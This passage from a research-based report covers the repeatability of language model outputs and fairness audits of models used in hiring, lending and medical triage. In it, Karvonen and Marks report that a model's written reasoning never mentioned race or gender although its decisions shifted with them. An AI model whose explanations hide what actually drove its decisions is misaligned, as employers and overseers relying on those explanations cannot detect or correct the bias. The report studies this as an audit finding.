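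Consistency matters particularly to financial firms because an auditor may ask them to reproduce a decision months later. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, tested five models on three tasks: answering questions about banks' annual filings, summarising client information and writing database queries. They ran each task 16 times per setting and counted two outputs as the same only if every character matched. At a temperature of zero, Qwen2.5-7B and Granite-3-8B were 100% consistent on all three tasks. On the questions about filings, Llama-3.3-70B was 75% consistent and Mistral Medium 56%. GPT-OSS-120B was 12.5% consistent on every task. At a temperature of 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B's consistency fell to 56% on the questions about filings but stayed at 100% on database queries.

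Khatchadourian and Franco of IBM conclude that the architecture of very large models makes them unsuitable for regulated work, which is a more general claim than their evidence supports. They tested only one model of that size, GPT-OSS-120B, and with 16 runs the 95% confidence interval for its score extends from 3.5% to 36%. The model also reasons before it answers, which gives rounding errors more opportunities to alter the text. Thinking Machines Lab had already made a model almost twice as large give identical answers by changing only the serving software, as described below.

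Exact text is also a poor measure of whether a decision is stable. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), another study from IBM, recorded 2,957 runs of agents, which are models that call tools such as database lookups to reach a decision. In one configuration, the agent reached the same decision in every trial for 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order for only 26%. In some other cases, the tool calls were identical but the decisions differed. An auditor therefore has to specify in advance whether the decisions or the tool calls must match.

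The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) gives figures that apparently come from another version of the same study, with more than 4,700 runs. Models with 7 to 20 billion parameters were almost perfectly repeatable but only 20% to 42% accurate. The leading models were 50% to 96% repeatable, and no model was both highly repeatable and highly accurate.

Models that judge answers can also be inconsistent. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge of which of two answers was better. The model made each of 50 comparisons ten times at a temperature of zero. It gave the same verdict every time on 40 of them. On the other ten, two runs chosen at random disagreed about a third of the time. The overall winner was the same in all ten rounds, so this judge could reliably rank two models but not decide individual close comparisons.

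### Making the computation repeatable

Engineers can remove the effect of the batch by fixing the order of addition, which is called batch-invariant computation. Thinking Machines Lab did this for the three kinds of operation in the network that add up long rows of numbers. To add 1,000 terms, ordinary software might split them into four pieces of 250 when four cores are free, and into a different number at another time. The batch-invariant version always takes 256 terms at a time, giving three pieces of 256 and one of 232 however many cores are free. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

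Repeatable answers take longer to produce. In the company's test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after some improvement. Two open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have since added deterministic modes. Xin and colleagues tested these modes on servers with several chips and found that each token took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long as usual. One user's need for a repeatable answer may also slow down everyone else on the server. According to *LLM-42* (2026), when one of eleven simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, the output of the whole batch fell by 56%.

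Newer methods slow generation much less. Detent, built by Xin and colleagues, keeps the fast routines and fixes only the choices between them that would otherwise depend on the batch. It takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the ordinary software. It also exactly reproduced all 512 answers sampled at a temperature of 1 with fixed seeds when they were rerun in other batches. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads every batch to a fixed shape, which yields 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant computation.

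Another remedy is to compute with more digits. When Yuan and colleagues used 32-bit numbers, the variation in accuracy almost vanished. The order of addition still changes, but the resulting differences are usually too small to alter a token.

Even in a deterministic mode, the same prompt can get different scores. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, call a system deterministic if, for a fixed model and server configuration, the same prompt and the same starting state of the sampler always give scores identical to the last bit. They tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang while changing the batching, the splitting of long prompts and the reuse of stored results. With Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four configurations passed every test. With Gemma3-4B, all four failed some tests of every kind. A mismatch in the last bit often leaves the text unchanged, so these failures matter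 more to an auditor who needs a strict guarantee than to a clinic. Qin and colleagues also built a system with a computer-checked proof that it meets their definition, but it runs more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode.

Users who run an open-weight model on their own server can switch on a deterministic mode, but users with only query access depend on the provider to do so. Even in that mode, answers are repeatable only as long as the model, software and hardware stay the same.

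Repeatable answers are not necessarily correct. Qin and colleagues note that a system can satisfy their definition and still compute the wrong scores. Detent barely changed accuracy on the mathematics problems, which was 93% to 95%. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same label in all twelve responses for 25 of the 30 legal items, but that label was wrong for four of the 25.

Determinism can remove useful information. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) opposes it outright, and the legal study gives at least one good reason for caution. Repeated calls in that study showed which cases were close for a model. A deterministic server would return the same side's argument every time, so the lawyer would not see that a case was close unless the software also reported the probabilities.

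Users with only query access can make answers more stable by asking the same question several times and taking the majority answer. If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, the majority of five independent answers is correct 84% of the time. But voting favours whichever answer the model gives most often, so if the model is correct only 30% of the time, the majority is correct just 16% of the time.

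### Right once and right every time

Accuracy on a single try conceals how often a model would be right on every try. Researchers therefore use two further measures, which pull in opposite directions. One, written pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. The other, written pass^k, is the chance that all k are. If each answer is correct with probability 0.95 and the tries are independent, then for five tries

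pass@5 = 1 − 0.05⁵ ≈ 99.99997%

pass^5 = 0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

The first measure suits work where someone can recognise a good answer and discard the rest, such as code that comes with tests. The second suits a clinic that acts on whatever the model returns. To be right on all five tries 95% of the time, the model would need to be right about 99% of the time on each try.

Real tries are not independent, because some questions are harder for a model than others. A wrong answer on the first try makes a wrong answer on the second more likely. The 77% assumes that every question carries the same 5% risk. Other patterns of error with the same single-try accuracy give very different results:

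| How the errors are spread | Right on one try | Right on all five |
|---|---|---|
| Every question has a 95% chance of a correct answer | 95% | 77% |
| 90% of questions always go right, 10% go right half the time | 95% | 90% |
| 95% of questions always go right, 5% never do | 95% | 95% |

Multiplying the single-try accuracy by itself therefore underestimates how often a model gets every try right when questions vary in difficulty. On *Humanity's First Exam*, the test of 544 easy questions by Kelly and colleagues, GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy was 97.8% on one try. If tries were independent, it would answer the same question correctly four times in a row 91.5% of the time, but it did so 97.5% of the time, so nearly all of its errors were on questions that it got wrong repeatedly. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest of the 18 models, scored 68.7% on one try and 52.6% on four, compared with the 22%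 expected if tries were independent.

A model can answer one version of a question correctly and fail a closely related one. The four versions in each family differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of an image. A model that failed one version was only slightly more likely to fail the others. If failures on the four versions were independent, raising Gemini 4 Carbon's four-try score to the fourth power would give the share of families in which it got every version right. That calculation predicts 77.4%, and the measured figure was 80.5%. When a leading model failed any version in a family, it usually failed only one.

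In the study's main result, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on one try, but gave sixteen correct answers out of sixteen (four tries at each of four versions) in only 86% of families on average. Most of this drop comes from asking four questions instead of one, rather than from random variation between tries. Even if these models had given the same answer to a question on every try, an accuracy of about 97% on each of four unrelated questions would leave only 88% of families fully correct. Random variation mattered more for the weaker models.

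Human testers who tried the original question of each family once, without tools, were right 90.8% of the time, which is below the best models. Kelly and colleagues didn't ask them to repeat a question or try the other versions, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%. The models found text-only families easier than families with images, and the nine best models got between 83% and 97% of the text-only families fully right.

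A clinic with the budget for a few hundred test calls to one of the stronger models would probably find more failures by using most of them on new versions of its questions than by repeating the same ones. It should still repeat some, because *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) found that repeated calls and reworded prompts measure different kinds of stability, and that a model acting as a judge can improve on one while getting worse on the other.

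## Fairness in hiring and lending decisions

Employers use language models to decide which applicants to interview, and lenders can use them to predict who will repay a loan. Researchers usually test these models for bias by changing the applicant's name and checking whether the decision changes. They have run such tests far more often for hiring than for lending.

Most models released since 2024 either treat Black and White names about equally or slightly favour Black ones, whereas human employers in field experiments favoured White ones. Many of these models also favour women. These averages are not very reassuring because the gaps grow under some prompts and change direction between occupations.

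### The paired-résumé audit

The method comes from labour economics. In an experiment published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, some with names common among White Americans and others with names common among Black Americans. Résumés with White-coded names received 50% more callbacks (invitations to the next stage), a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. In a study published in 2022, Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies and found a gap of 1.6 points.

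Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested fourteen language models as recruiters. They made up four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 real entry-level job postings, a total of 24,024 pairs. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name. They showed each model one candidate at a time, with the posting's company, job title, location and date, and asked it to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview. All models ran at temperature zero.

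A pair can end in four ways. The model may accept both candidates, reject both, accept only the White-coded one or accept only the Black-coded one. Let n be the number of pairs, a the number in which it accepts both, b the number in which it accepts only the White-coded candidate, and c the number in which it accepts only the Black-coded candidate. Then

White callback rate = (a + b)/n

Black callback rate = (a + c)/n

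Gap = (b − c)/n

The pairs in which both candidates get the same answer cancel out, so only the split pairs affect the gap. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the White-coded candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-coded one in 443:

Gap = (953 − 443)/24,024 = 510/24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

McNemar's test shows whether chance could produce such a difference. If race made no difference, each split pair would be like a coin toss, equally likely to favour either candidate. In 1,396 tosses we would expect 698 heads, with a standard deviation of about 19. The 953 pairs that favoured the White-coded name are more than 13 standard deviations above that. The test turns this into a single number, with a small correction for counting in whole pairs:

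χ² = (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c) = 509²/1,396 ≈ 186

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and one above 6.63 less than 1% of the time, so chance cannot plausibly explain this gap.

The coin-toss comparison assumes that the pairs are independent, but four pairs share each job posting, so Gao and colleagues also redrew whole postings at random 2,000 times and recalculated the gap each time. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 95% of the recalculated gaps lay between 1.82 and 2.43 points.

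### From favouring White names to favouring Black ones

Of the fourteen models, only GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured White-coded names. Nine significantly favoured Black-coded names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Even if no model were biased, fourteen tests at the 5% level would have a 51% chance of producing at least one false positive. Under a stricter threshold that allows for this, seven of the nine gaps favouring Black-coded names remain significant.

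The table shows seven of the fourteen models. A positive gap favours White-coded names, and a split pair is one in which only one candidate got a callback.

| Model | Callback rate | Gap (points) | Only White-coded accepted | Only Black-coded accepted | Split pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | 953 | 443 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% |
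| GPT-OSS-120B | 13% | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | 985 | 1,234 | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 | 871 | 904 | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 | 193 | 354 | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | 511 | 895 | 5.9% |

A model can have a small gap between groups and still often treat two equally qualified candidates differently because of their names. GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap, but it gave the two candidates different answers in 7.4% of pairs. Gemma-4-31B had a significant gap but gave different answers in only 2.3% of pairs. GPT-5.4-mini is therefore better on group fairness, and Gemma-4-31B is better on counterfactual fairness. The most extreme case is GPT-OSS-120B, which accepted few candidates and, in roughly 60% of the pairs where it accepted anyone, accepted only one of the two.

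When the model's decisions differ within pairs but favour each race equally often, the differences suggest that the model is reacting to particular names or varying at random, which can happen even at a temperature of zero, rather than preferring one race. The audit had no control pairs in which both names signal the same race, so it lacks a paraphrase baseline, which would show how much a harmless edit changes the model's decisions.

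Gao and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 percentage points between White-coded and Black-coded names is larger than the 1.6 points in the 2022 field experiment. But comparing percentage points makes the human employers look fairer relative to the model than they were. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of all candidates, so White-coded names received only about 2% more callbacks than Black-coded ones, compared with 50% more in the 2004 experiment. Accepting so many candidates also makes the model of little use for screening.

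The results for gender are similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the twelve other models favoured women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap. Gao and colleagues report that the race and gender gaps are positively correlated across models, and say this is consistent with a single cause in the models' training. But the correlation depends on GPT-3.5-turbo, falling from about 0.31 to about −0.07 in their published figures when that model is excluded. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest preference for women but no significant gap on race. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest preference for Black-coded names and only a small one for women.

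The claim of a reversal between model generations also relies on GPT-3.5-turbo, the only 2023 model in the audit. The part of the claim about later models is much better supported, because none of the thirteen models from eight providers significantly favoured White-coded names.

### Possible causes of the reversal

Gao and colleagues suggest that early models reproduced a preference for White names from their training text, that later training on human preferences overcorrected for it, and that newer training is bringing models closer to neutral. OpenAI's models fit this account, moving from +2.12 points in 2023 to −0.61 in 2024 and −0.14 in 2026. Some other models do not fit it, including GLM-5.1, the newest in the audit, which had the second-largest gap in favour of Black-coded names.

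*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing the same models' hiring decisions before and after later training. Models trained only to predict text were not very sensitive to an applicant's demographic group. After training to follow instructions and human preferences, they favoured female and Black candidates more and penalised disabled candidates more. This supports the idea that later training causes the preference for Black and female applicants, and fits less well with the idea that the raw text produces a strong preference for White ones. It also means that an employer cannot take a small gap on race or sex as evidence that a model treats disabled applicants fairly.

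Other audits complicate the picture:

- In an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious résumés, summarised in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, leading models favoured women but put Black men at a disadvantage. Gao and colleagues report one race gap per model for men and women together, so a disadvantage for Black men could cancel against an advantage for Black women.
- Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* describes an audit of résumés and interview transcripts in which models rated women and people of colour above White men.
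- Some tools use a language model to rank résumés by how well they match a job description, instead of asking it for a decision. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* describes a simulation of this kind with more than 550 job descriptions and 550 résumés, each combined with 80 names. The tools favoured White-sounding and male-sounding names, according to Science News Explores' *AI job-screening tools are very prejudiced, study finds*.

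How an employer poses the question also affects whether a model shows bias. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) found that when models chose between two CVs, both the candidates' gender and the order of the CVs affected the choice. In a report for the Manhattan Institute, Rozado adds that the gender disparity was not apparent when models assessed CVs one at a time. One reason may be that a model forced to choose between two equal candidates has only details like gender and order to base its choice on.

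### Larger gaps under realistic prompts

Most of these audits use short, artificial prompts. A real employer might also describe the company, explain what it looks for and tell the model to be selective. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether such details change the result.

The researchers used 111 real résumés from the information technology sector and varied the names to signal race and gender. Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. In the simple version of the task, the instructions seemed to work. The four open-weight models had racial gaps of less than two points, and the commercial models had almost none.

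Karvonen and Marks added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page to hiring prompts that kept the instructions against bias. Mistral Small 24B's gap in interview rates grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. With details about Meta, the commercial models GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap across the main comparisons was about 12 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

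The gaps stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks deleted the phrases in Meta's description about welcoming people from all backgrounds. These phrases might otherwise have explained why the models favoured minority applicants.

Small changes to the prompt had effects an employer could not easily have predicted. When the commercial models reasoned step by step before answering, the gap under the Meta prompt disappeared. It came back when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only candidates in the top 10%. In that last test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude Sonnet 4, which had rejected nearly every candidate.

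These gaps are several times larger than those Gao and colleagues measured. Their prompts also named the company and location, but did not describe the company's culture, tell the model to be selective or warn against bias. The two studies also used different résumés and models, so comparing them cannot show which detail matters most. Karvonen and Marks left out detailed job descriptions, which a real employer would normally include. For an employer, the safest conclusion is that test results apply only to the exact prompt tested.

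Reading a model's reasoning did not reveal the bias. In conditions with a statistically significant gap, Karvonen and Marks searched the written justifications for mentions of race or gender, had GPT-4o search them too, and found none. They then examined Claude Sonnet 4, which reasons at length before answering, in a setting where its interview rate was 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates. Its decision changed with the candidate's race or gender on 63 résumés, and its reasoning mentioned neither in any of these cases.

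Random variation may have caused some of these 63 changes, and in those cases there was no racial influence for the model's explanation to mention. But random variation is unlikely to explain a ten-point gap that consistently favours the same groups. An employer that reviews only the model's explanations would therefore see plausible reasons for each decision and miss the pattern across decisions.

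Removing names doesn't solve the problem either. In another test, Karvonen and Marks replaced the names on each résumé with one line about membership of a college's alumni network. They used Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, to signal Black candidates, and Georgetown and Emory to signal White ones. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. The colleges may also differ in prestige, but the remedy described next gives some evidence that race caused the preference.

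### Editing the model's activations

Karvonen and Marks tried to remove information about race from the model's calculations instead of telling the model to ignore it. As a model reads text, each layer of the network turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. We can treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If texts about White candidates tend to lie on one side of that space and texts about Black candidates on the other, the direction from one group to the other represents race.

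Their method, affine concept editing, has four steps:

1. Run the model on a set of synthetic texts and average the activations separately for each group. Call the two averages r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each number in the result by the standard deviation of that activation, so that naturally large activations do not dominate. Then scale the result to length one. This gives the direction u.
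3. Measure how far each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint, b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u).
4. While the model reads a real résumé, move every activation vector v along u until it reaches the midpoint:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

The dot product v·u measures how far v lies along the direction u. After the edit, v′·u equals b for every candidate, and the part of v perpendicular to u is unchanged.

For a two-dimensional example, suppose u = (0.6, 0.8) and the two group averages lie at 3 and 1 along u, so their midpoint is b = 2. A résumé with v = (3, 1) lies at 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, which is 0.6 above b. The edit therefore subtracts 0.6u, giving v′ = (2.64, 0.52), which lies at exactly 2. A résumé that started at 1.4 would also end up at 2. The model can then no longer use position along u to distinguish the two résumés, though it might still detect race from a more complicated pattern.

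Karvonen and Marks made the edit for race and gender together, at every layer and every token. They set the component to the midpoint because setting it to zero, which is simpler, stopped Google's Gemma-3 models from giving valid answers.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below one point. It also worked on résumés that signalled race only through a college, even though the direction used for the edit came from unrelated synthetic texts. This suggests that the models had inferred race from the college rather than merely reacting to its prestige. In settings that were already unbiased, the edit changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points.

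The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B.

The method requires access to the weights because it involves reading and changing numbers in the middle of the model's calculation. Karvonen and Marks could measure the gaps in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, but could apply the method only to the four open-weight models. An employer using a commercial model would have to ask the provider to make the edit, and could then check the result only by running its own paired audit.

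### New stereotypes about invented groups

All the biases described so far concern groups that appear in the model's training text. Researchers from Princeton University and the University of Chicago tested whether models also form biases about groups that do not exist. Yildirim (2026) describes their experiment in the Gizmodo article *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On*.

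Fifteen models played a hiring game that earlier researchers had designed for people. The player assigns candidates to jobs and learns after each choice whether the hire succeeded. Every candidate belongs to one of four invented ethnic groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, and all candidates are equally likely to succeed in any job. Human players still came to associate groups with jobs. If a Tufa doctor failed, for example, they tended not to hire another Tufa as a doctor. The models formed these associations much more strongly than people did. OpenAI's o3 separated the groups the most, and newer and larger models within a family were generally more biased than older and smaller ones.

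The researchers attribute this to too little exploration. A player who sees one group succeed in a job has a reason to keep choosing that group, but then never learns how the other groups would have done. Suppose that every hire has a 70% chance of success and a model never again gives a job to a group whose first member failed in it. The model will then exclude groups from jobs in 30% of the combinations it tries, on average, even though the groups do not differ.

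In this game, hires succeed equally often whichever group they come from, so a model with strong stereotypes performs as well as one with none. The employer would not notice the stereotypes from its results, and the feedback never corrects them.

A standard paired audit cannot detect this either, because it presents each résumé to a model with no history. The risk applies mainly to systems that keep a record of earlier hires and use it in later decisions. An employer could test for it by repeating the audit after the system has been running for some time. The game is much simpler than real hiring, where a résumé contains more information than a group and a job, so the effect may differ in size in practice.

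### Gaps that change direction between occupations

News reports in November 2026 covered a study of some 35,000 résumés. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) identifies the primary source as *Automating inequality?*, a paper by researchers at Bocconi University in Milan that appeared online in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 16 November. Elass (2024) had registered the experiment in May 2024, in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*.

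The study examines models that write résumés as well as models that judge them. Six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1, wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, with the applicant's gender assigned at random. Models then scored the applicants and suggested salaries. Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, gives the main results:

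- In occupations where women hold less than 10% of the jobs, female applicants scored about 2.7% lower than men. Where women hold more than 80%, they scored higher by about the same amount. Across all occupations, the difference almost vanished.
- In a simulated selection, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely to reach the shortlist.
- When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, the suggested salaries were 1.6% lower for women on average, or about $79 a month on a salary of $5,000.

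Some models gave the same résumé a different score when only the stated gender changed. Bias also entered when models wrote the résumés, as they more often described women as friendly and helpful. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct signs of gender, a separate program could still identify the assigned gender from the wording 81% of the time. Hiding names from an employer's screening model therefore does not remove differences that another model has written into the résumé.

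In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School, who did not work on the study, notes that asking the models to be neutral had almost no effect on bias, while asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%. Adding detail about education and experience made the résumés more alike but did not remove the bias in scoring.

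The pattern also appears outside the United States. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) created more than 14,000 CVs typical of the Mexican labour market and switched only the name and stated gender. The same CV scored higher when presented as a man's for traditionally male jobs such as truck driver, and when presented as a woman's for jobs such as nursing.

Carrasco Farré argues that these opposite effects explain why earlier studies disagreed, since the average depends on which occupations a study includes. This is plausible but probably incomplete. Karvonen and Marks found a preference for women in tests with information technology résumés, although men are the majority in that field, and many of the gaps measured by Gao and colleagues are too consistent to be explained by the choice of jobs. The results also vary with how the prompt signals gender. When the Bocconi researchers used names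 instead of stating gender directly, five of the six models still suggested lower salaries for women in occupations with large pay gaps, but GPT-5.4 suggested higher ones.

### The four-fifths rule and pooled results

Paired audits use fictitious candidates, so researchers study what happens to real ones by comparing the rates at which a tool recommends different groups. Under the four-fifths rule, US regulators flag a selection process if it recommends any group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-recommended group.

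Whether the rule flags anything depends on how the tester groups the jobs. Suppose an employer uses one tool for two jobs:

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 300 of 500 (60%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 0.83 |
| Finance | 100 of 500 (20%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 0.67 |
| Both together | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 1.00 |

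The tool's results for the finance job fail the rule, even though the combined figures are equal. A Black applicant for the finance job does not benefit from the tool favouring Black applicants for warehouse work.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* followed 4 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,700 job postings at 150 employers, all of which used the same vendor's tool. The tool's recommendations showed no adverse impact when pooled across all positions. When each position was examined separately, however, 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied to a position where the recommendations for their group failed the four-fifths rule. If the tool had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most-favoured group, 40,000 more of their applications would have gone forward.

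Stanford HAI describes the vendor's tools as machine learning models that label each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend", and does not identify them as language models. The figures therefore cannot be used to estimate bias in language models, although the arithmetic of pooling applies to any tool.

A fair tool can also fail the four-fifths rule by chance when few people apply. If two groups of 20 people apply for a job and the tool recommends each person with a probability of 30%, one group's recommendation rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's about 62% of the time. With 2,000 people in each group, this would almost never happen. The postings in the Stanford study drew an average of about 2,350 applications, so chance is a smaller concern there, but an employer checking a single vacancy with few applicants also needs a significance test.

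The rule can also miss bias. Nearly all the gaps that Gao and colleagues measured would pass it. For example, GPT-3.5-turbo accepted Black-coded names at 98% of the rate for White-coded ones, despite overwhelming evidence of bias. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku, which accepted men at about 79% of the rate for women. Failing the rule does not prove that a tool reacted to race, because real applicants from different groups may also differ in their qualifications. A paired audit can separate these explanations, which is a good reason to run both tests.

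Many employers now depend on the same few vendors, so many of them may reject the same applicants. If four employers each reject half of their applicants independently, about 6% of people who apply to all four will be rejected everywhere. If all four use the same model with the same criteria, the figure could be 50%. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) compares hiring decisions by models from ten providers and finds that their biases are correlated. The share of candidates systemically shut out ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups. Switching to another provider may therefore help a rejected group less than an employer would expect.

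### Lending, and why fairness criteria conflict

A lender usually has a table with one row for each applicant, listing details such as income, debts and past defaults. To use a language model, the lender can turn each row into text and ask the model whether the applicant will repay. Brookings notes that testers have used names to reveal discrimination in mortgage lending, but a row of financial data may not contain a name or any other clear signal of race. In that case, the lender has to compare outcomes between groups and decide which outcomes should be equal.

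A model usually cannot make every fairness measure equal across groups. Suppose 50% of loan applicants in group A would repay, compared with 20% in group B. In both groups, the model approves 80% of those who would repay (true positives) and 20% of those who would not (false positives). It satisfies equalised odds because these two rates are the same in both groups, but it approves 50% of all applicants in group A and only 32% in group B.

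In group A, the model approves 400 of the 500 people who would repay and 100 of the 500 who would not, so 80% of its 500 approvals are right. In group B, it approves 160 of the 200 who would repay and 160 of the 800 who would not, so only 50% of its 320 approvals are right. An approved applicant is therefore more likely to repay in group A, even though the model's error rates are identical in both groups.

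This is not a peculiarity of the numbers. Let p be the share of a group that would repay, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate. Among approved applicants, the odds of repayment are

(share who repay)/(share who default) = (TPR/FPR) × p/(1 − p)

In the example, TPR/FPR is 4 in both groups. For group A, p/(1 − p) is 1, so the odds that an approved applicant repays are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. For group B, p/(1 − p) is 0.25, so the odds are 1 to 1, a probability of 50%. If two groups have the same error rates but different values of p, these odds must differ unless the model approves no one who would default or no one who would repay.

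The lender could instead require approvals to be right equally often. If the model still approves 80% of group B's good applicants, it must then cut its false positive rate in that group from 20% to 5%:

| | Group A | Group B, equal error rates | Group B, approvals equally reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 400 of 500 | 160 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Would default, approved | 100 of 500 | 160 of 800 | 40 of 800 |
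| All approved | 500 (50%) | 320 (32%) | 200 (20%) |
| Approvals that are right | 80% | 50% | 80% |

Now a person who would default is four times as likely to get a loan in group A as in group B. Group B's approval rate has also fallen to 40% of group A's, from 64% under equal error rates, which already failed the four-fifths rule. Equal approval rates would require the model to approve 500 people in group B, of whom at most 200, or 40%, would repay.

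More accurate prediction does not remove the conflict over approval rates, because even a perfect model would approve the two groups at different rates, as with the clinic's older and younger patients. In a study of credit markets cited by Gao and colleagues, Fuster and colleagues (2022) found that machine learning models can predict better than older methods and still increase disparities between racial groups, because the groups do not benefit equally from the better predictions. Their study covers machine learning in general, not language models.

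The choice of fairness measure also affects comparisons between a language model and a conventional credit-scoring program. If one has the error rates in the table's middle column and the other has those in the last column, each is fairer by a different measure. A lender therefore has to choose the measure before testing which is fairer.

A lender can see what share of its approved borrowers repaid, but not how many rejected applicants would have repaid, which it needs to know to calculate the true positive rate. A lender that finds repayment rates of 80% and 50% in two groups of borrowers therefore cannot tell from its own records whether the model satisfies equalised odds.

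## Patient demographics, and telling bias from general instability

Language models sometimes give different medical advice when a tester changes only the patient's race, income, housing or sexual orientation. In the largest such study, from 2025, nine models recommended more scans for high-income patients and more mental health assessments for some gay and transgender patients.

Models also change their answers when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning. In one test from 2026, swapping the patient's sex changed 14.9% of a model's answers, but a paraphrase of the same length changed 14.1%. Many reported effects of sex may therefore reflect general instability. Instability is a weaker explanation for disparities that are large and always favour the same group.

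### Advice that changes with the patient's label

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further testing for low-income patients. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* adds that the models sent patients labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations much more often.

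Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026), in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, reports that models recommended a mental health assessment for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times more often than was clinically indicated. This figure probably overstates the effect of the demographic label, because a model that refers too many patients of every kind will exceed the physicians' rate for every group. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) explains that the team compared the labelled cases both with physicians' recommendations and with each model's answer to the same case without a label. Only the second comparison shows how much the label changed the model's recommendations.

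*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on the newer GPT-5 with 500 emergency cases. GPT-5's decisions varied with the patient's label at least as much as GPT-4o's, and apparently more on several measures. Changing the prompt helps only partly. It reduced bias in 67% of cases for GPT-4o, according to UCSF, and Bhansali (2025) still found disparities after using prompts to reduce socioeconomic bias.

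Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, used a similar design for bowel complaints. OpenAI's o1 wrote 100 cases, which two senior gastroenterologists reviewed. Ten models then answered four questions about each case, once without a label and once with each of 33 labels, giving 136,000 answers. The clearest differences concerned referral to mental health care:

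| Patient label | Odds ratio for referral, compared with no label | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Black and unhoused | 1.63 | 1.33–1.99 |
| Black transgender woman | 1.50 | 1.23–1.84 |
| Low income | 1.49 | 1.21–1.82 |
| Unemployed | 1.48 | 1.21–1.81 |

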